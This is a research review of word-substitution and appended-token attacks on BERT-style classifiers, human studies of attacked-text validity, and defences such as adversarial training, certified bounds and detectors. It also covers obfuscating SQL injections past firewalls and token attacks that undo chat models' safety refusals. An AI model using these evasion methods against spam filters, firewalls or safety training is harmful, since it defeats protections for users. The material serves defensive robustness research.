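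Testing the objection requires human readers. In four studies, people answered questions about texts or word substitutions produced by TextFooler, but the questions differed between studies and the answers varied widely.

### Whether readers still give the same label

Jin and colleagues, who built TextFooler, used it on 100 short film reviews and shuffled the edited reviews with the originals. Two native English speakers then labeled them all. The labels for the original and edited versions agreed in 92% of cases. Agreement was 85% when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Small word changes matter more in that task. For example, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat who is running, but "a girl is running" does not. Swapping "kid" for "girl" in a film review would not change its label.

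The 92% figure is based on 100 reviews, so its margin of error is about five points either way. The reviews came from an attack on the recurrent network rather than on BERT, which took slightly more edits to fool. Nobody rated the news items, in which TextFooler changed 22% of the words.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, repeated the test with 378 participants and nine attacks on classifiers of film, restaurant and other service reviews. Each participant labeled five attacked texts mixed with five unrelated originals, none longer than 50 words. Participants also said whether each text looked computer-altered and later rated, from 1 to 4, how well other attacked texts kept the meaning of their originals.

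| Texts | Given the right label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
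| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unedited originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Participants gave 28.1% of the attacked texts the wrong label, but they also mislabeled 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points. The average hides a wide spread. With two classes, guessing gives 50%, so readers of BAE and CLARE texts could hardly tell what the reviewer thought. Both attacks take their substitutes from a language model that predicts words from context, as BERT-Attack does, and a word that fits the context can easily mean something else. TextFooler's 85.9% rests on about 190 judgements and does not differ significantly from the figure for originals. BERT-Attack had seemed the more efficient of the two because it needed fewer edits, but some of those edits evidently worked by changing the class. (The swap in *TCAB* came from IGA, which has the best label score in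 the table, so one bad example is a poor guide to an attack's average.)

Long texts also tend to keep their meaning better than short ones. *LBA* reports a test in which ten volunteers labeled reviews edited by five attacks that use only a classifier's output labels. The volunteers gave the original label to 63% to 70% of the short film reviews. For long reviews, the figure was 87% to 91% for four of the attacks and 64% for the fifth. A long review usually states its verdict several times, so an attack is probably less likely to reverse that verdict by accident.

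*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that, on sentences from financial news, 59% of texts from its own attack kept their label, compared with 50% from the most successful rival attack. Paraphrases from an ordinary paraphrasing program all kept their label but fooled the classifier far less often. The paper says such rates depend on the instructions, the strictness of the raters and the choice of texts, so comparisons are safest within one study.

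### Whether the text still says the same thing

An edit can change a review's meaning without changing its verdict. Replacing "a tedious thriller" with "a tedious comedy" keeps the review unfavourable but describes a different film. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) therefore had people judge whether attacks preserved meaning. For each combination of attack and text collection, they took 100 successful attacks and showed each pair of original and edited texts to ten paid online workers. The workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 to 5. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of an older genetic attack averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues had proposed 4, "agree", as the minimum.

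Jin and colleagues had also asked about meaning and got a far better result, 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they asked judges whether the two sentences were similar, and Morris and colleagues argue that people call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Small differences in the wording of the instructions can matter a great deal. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. The researchers then added a note explaining that two words can fit the same sentence without meaning the same thing.

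Morris and colleagues next made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, based on human ratings, and rejected any edit that added a grammatical error.

| Texts | Meaning rating, before → after | Success against BERT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Long film reviews, IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
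| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in attack success. Without it, success rose again to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added about one percentage point at most. A weak search does not explain the drop, because a genetic algorithm under the same strict limits succeeded on only 12.0% of short film reviews despite using over 160 times as many queries.

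Some of the edits behind the other 70 or 80 points may have kept the meaning. A threshold on a similarity score removes good substitutions along with bad ones, and Hauser and colleagues found that readers accepted many substitutions that scored below the strict limits. The attack also swaps only single words and never rephrases a whole clause. BERT's accuracy against edits that keep the meaning is therefore no higher than the low success rates suggest, and may be much lower.

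Some of the remaining successes are hard to dispute. BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as unfavourable, but switched to favourable when the attack changed "film" to "films".

A simpler flaw explains part of the original TextFooler's success. Hauser and colleagues point out that it compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so small changes can add up to a large one. When they compared every version with the original text instead, at the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

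Better programs may still fail to preserve meaning as long as they swap single words. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people chose the substitutions and were told to keep the text valid. They preserved meaning and naturalness no better than the best programs did, although they needed only a handful of queries.

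### From single substitutions to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues produced the most damaging estimate, that only 1% to 4% of successful attacks are valid. They based it on ratings of individual word substitutions, not whole texts. They collected 100 substitutions from each of four attacks and showed each one to five workers inside an 11-word fragment. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the substitution preserved the fragment's meaning, and it counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree". The share of valid substitutions was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS (which takes synonyms from WordNet), 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

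They called an attacked text valid only if every substitution in it was valid. Let q be the share of valid substitutions and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. Then

share of valid attacks ≈ p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

TextFooler's q is 0.24, so a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has 5.8%, and a text with five has 0.08%. If, to use invented shares, a tenth of the attacks changed one word, a tenth changed two and the rest changed five, about 3% of the attacked texts would be valid (2.4% + 0.58% + 0.06%). With the real shares, Hauser and colleagues got about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

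The multiplication assumes that substitutions are independent. But good substitutions may well cluster in the same texts, because some texts have many words with close synonyms. In the extreme case, 24% of texts would contain only good substitutions and the rest only bad ones. With five substitutions per text, 24% of texts would then be valid, instead of the 0.08% that multiplication gives.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but think it makes their estimate too generous. Their first reason, that readers who accept two changes separately may reject them together, is plausible. Their second reason is weaker. They argue that most attacks choose the final substitution for its similarity, so it tends to be milder than the earlier ones. But in a one-word attack the only substitution is also the final one, so these attacks would be valid more often than the formula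 implies, and they account for most of the total in the invented example.

The estimate suggests that few attacked texts keep their exact meaning, but the figure has a wide margin of error. It also doesn't measure whether an edit changes the correct label. Changing "a tedious thriller" to "a tedious comedy" is invalid by this standard, but the review is still negative, so a classifier that calls it favourable is wrong.

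### The gap that remains under each standard

The studies conflict much less when label preservation, meaning preservation and naturalness are treated separately. A text keeps its label if a reader would still put it in its original class. It keeps its meaning if it still means what it did before, and it is natural if it looks like something a person wrote. Most of TextFooler's texts keep their label, far fewer keep their meaning, and about two in five look natural. Meaning preservation is usually a stricter standard than label preservation, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but would change the label if the task were to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

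The table below compares the standards by applying each to the same result. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, a loss of 74.5 points. For each standard, the table keeps only the share of that loss that meets it and counts BERT's original answer as correct for the rest. The row for the strict attack instead uses the 10.6% success rate that Morris and colleagues found when they reran the attack.

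| Standard | Share of successes that meet it | Points lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 74.5 | 11.5% |
| Same label (Jin and colleagues) | 92% | 68.5 | 17.5% |
| Same label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 85.9% | 64.0 | 22.0% |
| Looks unaltered (Morris and colleagues) | 43.0% | 32.0 | 54.0% |
| Looks unaltered (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 38.5% | 28.7 | 57.3% |
| Same meaning, strict attack (Morris and colleagues) | – | 9.1 | 76.9% |
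| Every substitution keeps the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | about 4% | 3.0 | 83.0% |

These figures are rough because several of the ratings come from attacks on other classifiers or other kinds of text. They also favour BERT because, except in the strict attack, the calculation discards a bad edit without letting the attacker look for a better one.

For TextFooler, the objection removes between 6 and 11 points of the 74.5-point gap if an edited review only has to keep its verdict, and nearly all of the gap if every word has to keep its meaning. A sentiment classifier's job is to report the verdict, so label preservation is the right test of whether it made an error, and by that test most of the gap is real. The objection is much stronger against BAE and CLARE, because readers label those texts barely better than chance, which makes the attacks' success rates poor evidence of classifier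 errors.

### Automatic scores and language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most attack papers rely on automatic scores, which can miss much of the change in meaning. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) loosened BERT-Attack's threshold and doubled its list of substitutes for *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, an entry in a contest to fool misinformation detectors. The attack's success rate against a BERT propaganda detector rose from 69% to 80%, while the automatic similarity score fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, although they noted that the extra substitutes were less closely related to the original words.

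Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, report that automatic measures in that contest matched human judgement poorly. They had two linguists compare the output of older attacks with that of their own, in which a language model proposes the rephrasings. In every task, the linguists preferred the new attack for keeping the meaning in 64% to 75% of the cases with a clear choice. But when both linguists made a clear choice between the same two texts, they agreed only 75% of the time about meaning and 63% about naturalness, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement between studies may reflect how hard it is to judge whether a text has kept its meaning.

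Researchers have recently begun using language models to judge whether attacked texts keep their meaning. *LBA* had GPT-4o label texts that had fooled BERT. GPT-4o gave the original label to between 61% and 66% of the attacked short film reviews, compared with 91.5% of the unedited ones. On Yelp reviews the figures were between 92% and 95%, compared with 98.4%. This method risks circularity because GPT-4o is itself acting as a classifier. If it rejects the original label, either the text has changed class or the attack has fooled GPT-4o as well. In the same paper, attacks aimed at a smaller model of the GPT-4o family succeeded on 72% of short reviews. Still, the volunteers gave the original label to between 63% and 70% of the attacked short reviews, which is close to GPT-4o's result and suggests that most of the texts whose labels it rejected had become unclear or changed class.

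A judge can instead compare the two texts directly. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which studies rewritten inputs that make language models invent facts, includes such a check on 150 examples. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether two texts meant the same thing was 0.68 between Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and one human annotator, 0.64 between Gemini and the other annotator, and 0.63 between the two humans. The model was therefore about as good a judge as a second person, though the humans' kappa of 0.63 shows that a second person is not very reliable.

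That result may not carry over to other attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels on a different question, whether a chatbot's answer to an adversarial prompt was harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they overstated the attacks' success. One cause was that attacks produce distorted texts unlike those the judges were trained to recognise. A language model judging edited reviews could face the same problem.

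### What the attacker needs

A spammer needs the recipient to understand the offer, but the message does not have to look untouched. Good-word attacks keep the offer understandable because they only add words to the original message. The validity objection therefore does not apply to the padded spam of 2004 and 2005, though it does apply to the synonym scenario of Dalvi and colleagues. Morris and colleagues give the similar example of people who download illegal copies of documents. These people know that somebody has altered the file but do not mind as long as the content survives.

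A seller who posts fake reviews has to fool the classifier and also convince readers that a customer wrote them, so the reviews must sound natural. Someone spreading a false claim needs the edited text to still make that claim. Przybyła and colleagues describe a BERT-Attack edit that replaced only one word of a propaganda text, the newspaper name "Guardian", with "forward". The change broke the grammar and removed a key piece of information.

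Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise ask researchers to state which threat they are studying and choose criteria that fit it. Their own naturalness figure probably overstates how suspicious ordinary readers would be, because participants, unlike people skimming their mail, were told in the questionnaire about computer-altered text and asked to look for it. The participants also flagged a fifth of the unedited reviews.

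An attacker can discard bad edits. If a program rewrote an advertisement 1,000 times and only 4% of the versions were usable, a spammer would still have about 40 to choose from, and a mailing needs only one. A low share of valid edits therefore gives a mail filter little protection, though it is a good reason to distrust an attack's published success rate.

In web security, an edited attack is valid if it still works, regardless of how it reads to people. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, hoping the site will run it. A filter called a web application firewall tries to block such requests. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) describes a program that disguises them by adding spaces or comments, inserting conditions that are always true, or writing numbers in another base. The database ignores the extra spaces and comments and runs the same attack, so an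 edit that gets past the firewall exposes a real error.

In *WADBERT*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an even simpler change. A web request often carries a list of named values, such as an item number and a message, and reordering them leaves the attack logic the same. The researchers reversed the order in every test request, including harmless ones, and ran six existing detectors on two collections. The detectors' F-measures fell by between 2.5 and 11.4 points, mostly because of false alarms. The share of alarms that were real fell by between 4 and 21 points, while the share of attacks caught never fell by more than 5 points and sometimes rose. An intruder would gain little from this edit alone, but the researchers did not search for the order that would best hide each attack.

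## Experiments with defences and larger models

If a successful attack only has to preserve a review's verdict, most of TextFooler's successes were real classifier errors, so developers have good reason to look for defences. But a defence can reduce clean accuracy, and it may work only against attackers who don't know about it. Lowd and Meek's retrained mail filters stopped the word lists made for the old filters, but they did not search for new lists that might beat the retrained ones. Only some later defences of neural classifiers were tested against an adaptive attack, which is one designed or re-run against the defence itself.

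### Retraining on attacked texts

Adversarial training means training a classifier on texts modified to fool it, with their correct labels. Jin and colleagues tried a simple version in 2019. They ran TextFooler on BERT's training texts, added the versions that fooled BERT to the training set, retrained BERT from scratch and attacked the new model. On short film reviews, accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and TextFooler had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%. These gains are real, because TextFooler searched for new edits against the retrained model, but most of the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack remained. Jin and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and did not report how it affected clean accuracy.

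The texts added by this method exploit the old model's errors, but the retrained model may make different ones. The alternative is to generate new attacked texts throughout training, which takes far longer. Hauser and colleagues compared both methods with their own, which needs less computation and replaces words at random with loosely similar ones. The table shows clean accuracy and TextFooler's success rate for each.

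| How BERT was trained | Training time, AG News | Clean accuracy, AG News | Attack success, AG News | Clean accuracy, Yelp | Attack success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19 minutes | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Attacked texts collected once | 45 hours | 94.3% | 56.2% | 96.7% | 95.1% |
| Attacked texts generated throughout | 160 hours | 92.8% | 34.5% | 95.9% | 59.5% |
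| Random substitutions | 5.5 hours | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |

Training BERT on attacked texts that were collected only once made it slightly easier to attack on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suspect that Yelp reviews were too easy to attack to be useful for training, since 26% of the attacked versions differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. Generating new attacked texts throughout training worked best on AG News but lowered clean accuracy by almost two points. On Yelp they stopped that run early to save time, so its attack success rate of 59.5% might have fallen further.

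Researchers have also used a faster method, borrowed from work on images, that shifts each word's embedding slightly during training in the direction that most increases the loss, instead of searching for a real substitute. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) tested this on BERT with 1,821 sentences from film reviews. Clean accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.6%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 6.6% to 8.7%. A likely reason is that most of the shifted embeddings match no word, so the model trains on inputs that no attacker can send. A better pretrained model did not help much either. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, had 95.2% clean accuracy without any defence but only 8.6% under attack.

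The defences that did best in Wang and Lin's benchmark make the model less confident during training. This matters because TextFooler ranks words by how much the model's confidence falls when each is removed. If the model stays 99.9999% confident whichever word is missing, the differences are too small to guide the search, and the attack may fail even though working substitutions exist. Wang and Lin, following Raina and colleagues, call this an "illusion of robustness". The effect is a good reason to distrust any defence tested only with a standard attack. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler and TextBugger with default settings, so their ranking could change under attacks designed for each defence.

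### Random substitutions and a vote

Hauser and colleagues' complete defence had two steps and produced some of the best figures for BERT. In the first step, which gave the last row of the table above, the program copies each training text and replaces up to 40% of the words in the copy, choosing those that matter most to the model. It draws each replacement at random from words whose embedding similarity to the original is above 0.5, with probability proportional to 1 minus the similarity. This favours less similar words, which attacks tend to use. If the only candidates had similarities of 0.6 and 0.9, the program would choose the 0.6 word 80% of the time.

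In the second step, the program classifies a new text by making eight versions of it, each with 40% of the words replaced at random. It adds up the classifier's scores for all eight and picks the class with the highest total. The words an attacker chose are likely to be replaced in many of the versions.

| BERT classifier | Clean accuracy, AG News | TextFooler success, AG News | Clean accuracy, Yelp | TextFooler success, Yelp |
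|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Training step only | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Vote only | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |
| Both steps | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |

With both steps, the defence lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. But Hauser and colleagues did not test the vote against an adaptive attack. They attacked the classifier without the vote, saved the texts that fooled it, and then used the vote to relabel them. This corrected 92% of the saved texts from AG News, which lowered the attack's success rate from 52.4% to 3.9%. Only the 52.4% therefore comes from an attacker who could query the defence being tested. The defence also used the same similarity threshold as the attack, which a real defender would not know.

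Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an attacker would query the whole system, including the vote. They expect it to remain hard to attack, because random answers make it difficult to tell which words matter. Their results give some reason to doubt this, since the vote corrected 92.1% of the AG News attacks with four versions of each text and 93.0% with 32. The benefit therefore comes mostly from averaging, and the exact random choices matter little. An attacker could search for edits that fool the average, repeating queries where the answers are noisy, as Lowd and Meek pointed out for mail filters.

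### Training on one attack to resist another

A defender also has to guess which edits will come. Character swaps are quick to generate, so training on them would be convenient if it also protected against word substitutions. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with DeepWordBug, an attack that turns "poorly" into "pKorly". They count such edits as unrealistic, and a proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful ones, compared with 7.3% for TextFooler. (Readers in the later human study nevertheless judged most of TextFooler's texts to be computer-altered.)

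DistilBERT was trained for one round on ordinary texts and four on attacked ones, then tested against two synonym attacks, TextFooler and PWWS. The last two columns give the share of attacked texts that the classifier still labeled correctly.

| Texts | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Correct under TextFooler | Correct under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary texts | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
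| | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | Ordinary texts | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| AG News | Ordinary texts | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on DeepWordBug's character swaps helped a little, and training on TextFooler helped much more, even against PWWS. TextFooler and PWWS both substitute words, which probably explains why the protection carried over. Training with DeepWordBug for 20 rounds instead of five gave the classifier about four times as many attacked texts, but still helped less than training on TextFooler. The DeepWordBug texts were bunched together in the classifier's internal representation, while TextFooler's were more widely spread, so adding more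 DeepWordBug texts would leave the same areas uncovered.

The effect on clean accuracy was negligible on AG News, but training on TextFooler lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on film reviews and 2.6 on tweets, and training on DeepWordBug lowered it by 3.9 points on tweets. Dyrmishi and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as negligible. Their results on other kinds of data also make it hard to generalise about attacks that need little computation. Training on unrealistic examples completely protected detectors of traffic from hijacked computers against a realistic attack, but did little or nothing for malware detectors.

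### Certified training with interval bounds

A better search might break any of the defences above. Certified training avoids this by proving that no permitted edit can change the label. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) did this for edits that replace any or all of a text's words with similar ones. For each word, they chose permitted substitutes from its eight nearest neighbours in word embeddings that keep opposites apart. The median IMDB review had about 10³¹ permitted versions, far too many to check one by one.

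Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces the separate versions with a range for each number in the network. A simple invented classifier shows how this works. It gives each word a number, adds the numbers and labels a review unfavourable if the total is below zero.

| Word in the review | Permitted words and their numbers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| dull | dull −0.9, boring −1.1, slow −0.4 | −1.1 to −0.4 |
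| plot | plot 0.0, story 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Total | | −1.1 to −0.2 |

The highest possible total is −0.2, so all six versions get the label "unfavourable". The proof took two sums, one for each end of the range. A 100-word review with three choices for each word has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ versions, but the method would still need only two sums. In a neural network, the method calculates the ranges for each layer from those of the layer before, until it reaches a range for the score.

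The ranges cover every permitted text, but they may also cover combinations that no text produces. Suppose each word is represented by two numbers, and the permitted words are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the numbers add up to 1 for both words. The method keeps only a range of 0 to 1 for each number, so it allows sums from 0 to 2. If the label changes when the sum reaches 1.5, the method cannot certify the text, even though no permitted word would change the label. The certified share is therefore only a lower bound on robust accuracy.

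To keep the ranges narrow, Jia and colleagues made them part of the training objective:

objective = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Here κ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the worst case. Training starts with κ at zero and the ranges shrunk to single points, then gradually raises κ and widens the ranges to full size. The model also learns to adjust the word embeddings so that permitted substitutes fit into tighter ranges.

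On IMDB reviews with adversarially chosen substitutions, certified training gave 75% accuracy, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on random permitted substitutions. On the sentence-pair task, the figures were 75%, 41% and 71% respectively. Training on random substitutions probably did much better there because the attacker could change only one short sentence, so a random sample covered a much larger share of the possible edits.

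A certificate covers every attack that uses only the listed substitutes, so it doesn't need to be tested with an adaptive attack, but it gives no protection against other edits. For example, TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours for each word, and a spammer can add or misspell words. In the same year, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) extended the method to character swaps and reported clean accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training.

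*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too wide to certify anything with BERT. Methods based on random word replacements can certify larger models, but one of them, SAFER, reduced clean accuracy from 96% to 82% in the paper's comparison. The paper's method certified 90.6% of Yelp reviews and 76.5% of IMDB reviews, about seven points more than the next best method on each dataset.

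### Detecting attacked texts

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to recognise attacked texts before acting on their labels. Attacks often replace words with unusual ones. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler replaced in AG News appeared a median of 736 times in the training set, while their substitutes appeared a median of 18 times.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for adversarial text built on ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced. The detector hides the five tokens in a text that ELECTRA rates most suspicious. It flags the text if hiding them changes the classifier's confidence in its original answer by more than 0.3 (a squared difference above 0.09). In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a story about an e-mail scam. BERT's label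 for the story changed from science and technology, with 97% confidence, to "World", with 54% confidence. Hiding the suspicious words restored the original label with 96% confidence.

The detector caught 97.5% of TextFooler's texts on AG News and 99.1% on Yelp, with the threshold set so that it also flagged 10% of unedited texts. It needs only two queries to the classifier and does not change the classifier. But a 10% false-alarm rate would be a serious drawback in most uses. If TextFooler had edited 100 of 10,000 texts, the detector would flag about 98 of them and 990 unedited texts, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

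The attacked texts came from an existing collection and were made to fool BERT with no detector in place. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, which leaves many texts close to the boundary between classes, where hiding a few words can easily flip the label back. An adaptive attacker could keep editing until the classifier was confident in the wrong label, or use the publicly available ELECTRA model to choose less suspicious words. Zhu and colleagues do not report testing either. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) shows that detectors can themselves be attacked. Its attack lowered the accuracy of three earlier detectors by between 36 and 61 points on average, while the classifiers they protected did as well as before or better. Zhu and colleagues used two of the three detectors for comparison.

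### Model size without adversarial training

Larger language models are usually better at most tasks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are also more robust, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. The models came from Pythia, a series built for research, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers turned each model into a classifier and trained it on 20,000 examples of each task. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy across repeated training runs for the smallest and largest models.

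| Task | Pythia, 7.6 million | Pythia, 11.6 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| More helpful of two chatbot replies | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Less harmful of two chatbot replies | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| Whether two passwords match | 99.5% | 99.5% | – | – |
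| Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | – | – |

The main attack searched for ten tokens to append to each text to make the classifier mislabel it. As with good words, the original text stays intact, so the correct label rarely changes. Two of the tasks were designed so that the appended tokens can't change it, and Howe and colleagues checked a sample of texts from the others by hand. But the tokens are usually gibberish, so a person would notice them at once.

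On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million, and in the word-length task size made no visible difference. With Qwen2.5, larger models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmful replies but not on spam. Clean accuracy on spam was at least 98% at every size, so a developer could not have told from it how differently the models behaved under attack.

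An additional test on Qwen2.5's chat models showed a more consistent pattern. The larger the model, the less often appended tokens made it answer a harmful request it had previously refused. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' safety training, which the other classifiers had not had. This explanation fits their later results, but the test did not separate the effect of size from that of safety training.

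Attackers gained much more predictably from extra computing power. In most cases the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, roughly followed the formula

odds = c × (computation)^a,

where c and a depend on the model and the task. If a were 0.5, for example, four times as much computation would double the odds. An attack that had succeeded on 10% of texts, with odds of 1 to 9, would then have odds of 2 to 9 and succeed on 18%. A single success rate therefore describes a model only at one level of attacker effort.

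### Adversarial training across model sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the attack, using Pythia models of every size and Qwen2.5 models up to 7 billion parameters. In each round, they ran the attack on 200 new texts against the current model and added the attacked texts to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from this pool and from ordinary training data. They made the attack stronger in later rounds. Repeating the attack let them find the errors that remained after earlier training, which they could not have done by collecting attacked texts only once.

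After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds it fell below 5% for models of all sizes. The protection held against new attacks, including one with twice as many search steps as any used in training. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Howe and colleagues measured it on 500 texts, so they could have missed a loss of about one percentage point on spam.

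These gains are much larger than those Jin and colleagues got from retraining BERT, but the two attacks are very different. TextFooler changes the words that carry a review's meaning. Appended gibberish leaves those words unchanged and always comes at the end, so a model can learn to ignore odd text there.

Howe and colleagues then tested whether the protection held when the added tokens were moved. When the tokens came 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the front, no model was reliably protected. The front-placement test used only one training run for each size because it took a lot of computation, but chance is unlikely to explain a failure at every size. Good words also did the most damage at the front in Tang and Li's experiment. A spammer can put extra words anywhere,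 so low attack success rates for appended tokens are weak evidence of a spam filter's robust accuracy.

Training on a weak attack, which used randomly chosen tokens, was less useful. It cut the stronger search's success rate against small Pythia models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models little. Training on the stronger search protected models of all sizes against a weaker attack.

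Later work on other text systems also suggests that size helps mainly when combined with adversarial training. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied search models that match queries to documents. As the models and their training sets grew, robustness followed no clear pattern in ordinary models but improved smoothly in adversarially trained ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested three reward models, which rate chatbot answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and no known adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and an attack that inserts sentences succeeded more often as size increased. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results are further evidence against relying on size alone.

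### The cost of attack and defence

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but each round took so much more computation that the total cost was higher. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the attacker's costs. Howe and colleagues therefore calculated how much computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted both costs on logarithmic scales, where a straight line with slope s means that

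attack cost = k × (defence cost)^s.

With a slope of 1, doubling the defender's spending doubles what the attacker must spend. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who spends 100 times as much forces the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. At that slope, if both sides increase their spending by the same factor, attacks succeed more often. The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so at any fixed size the attacker has the advantage as budgets grow.

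The trend across sizes may favour the defender, because adversarial training made larger models more expensive to attack, which corresponds to a larger k in the formula. Suppose that s is 0.5 and a defender spends ten times as much, partly on a larger model with ten times the k. The attacker's cost then rises by a factor of 10 × √10, or about 32, compared with 10 for the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking large enough models could eventually cost more than defending them.

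That prediction extends the trend beyond the largest model Howe and colleagues trained this way, which had 11.6 billion parameters. It also assumes that the attacker uses the attack the defender prepared for, and the slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack or the position of the tokens changed. On the other hand, they note that generating attacked texts for training with less computation could help the defender. The defender also trains the model once to protect every text, while this attacker repeats the search for each text. A spammer who found tokens that worked on many messages, like Lowd and Meek's lists of good words, would avoid most of that computation.

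### The cost in clean accuracy for images

Adversarial training has usually reduced clean accuracy much more in image classifiers than in text classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models. Its fairest comparison matches each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

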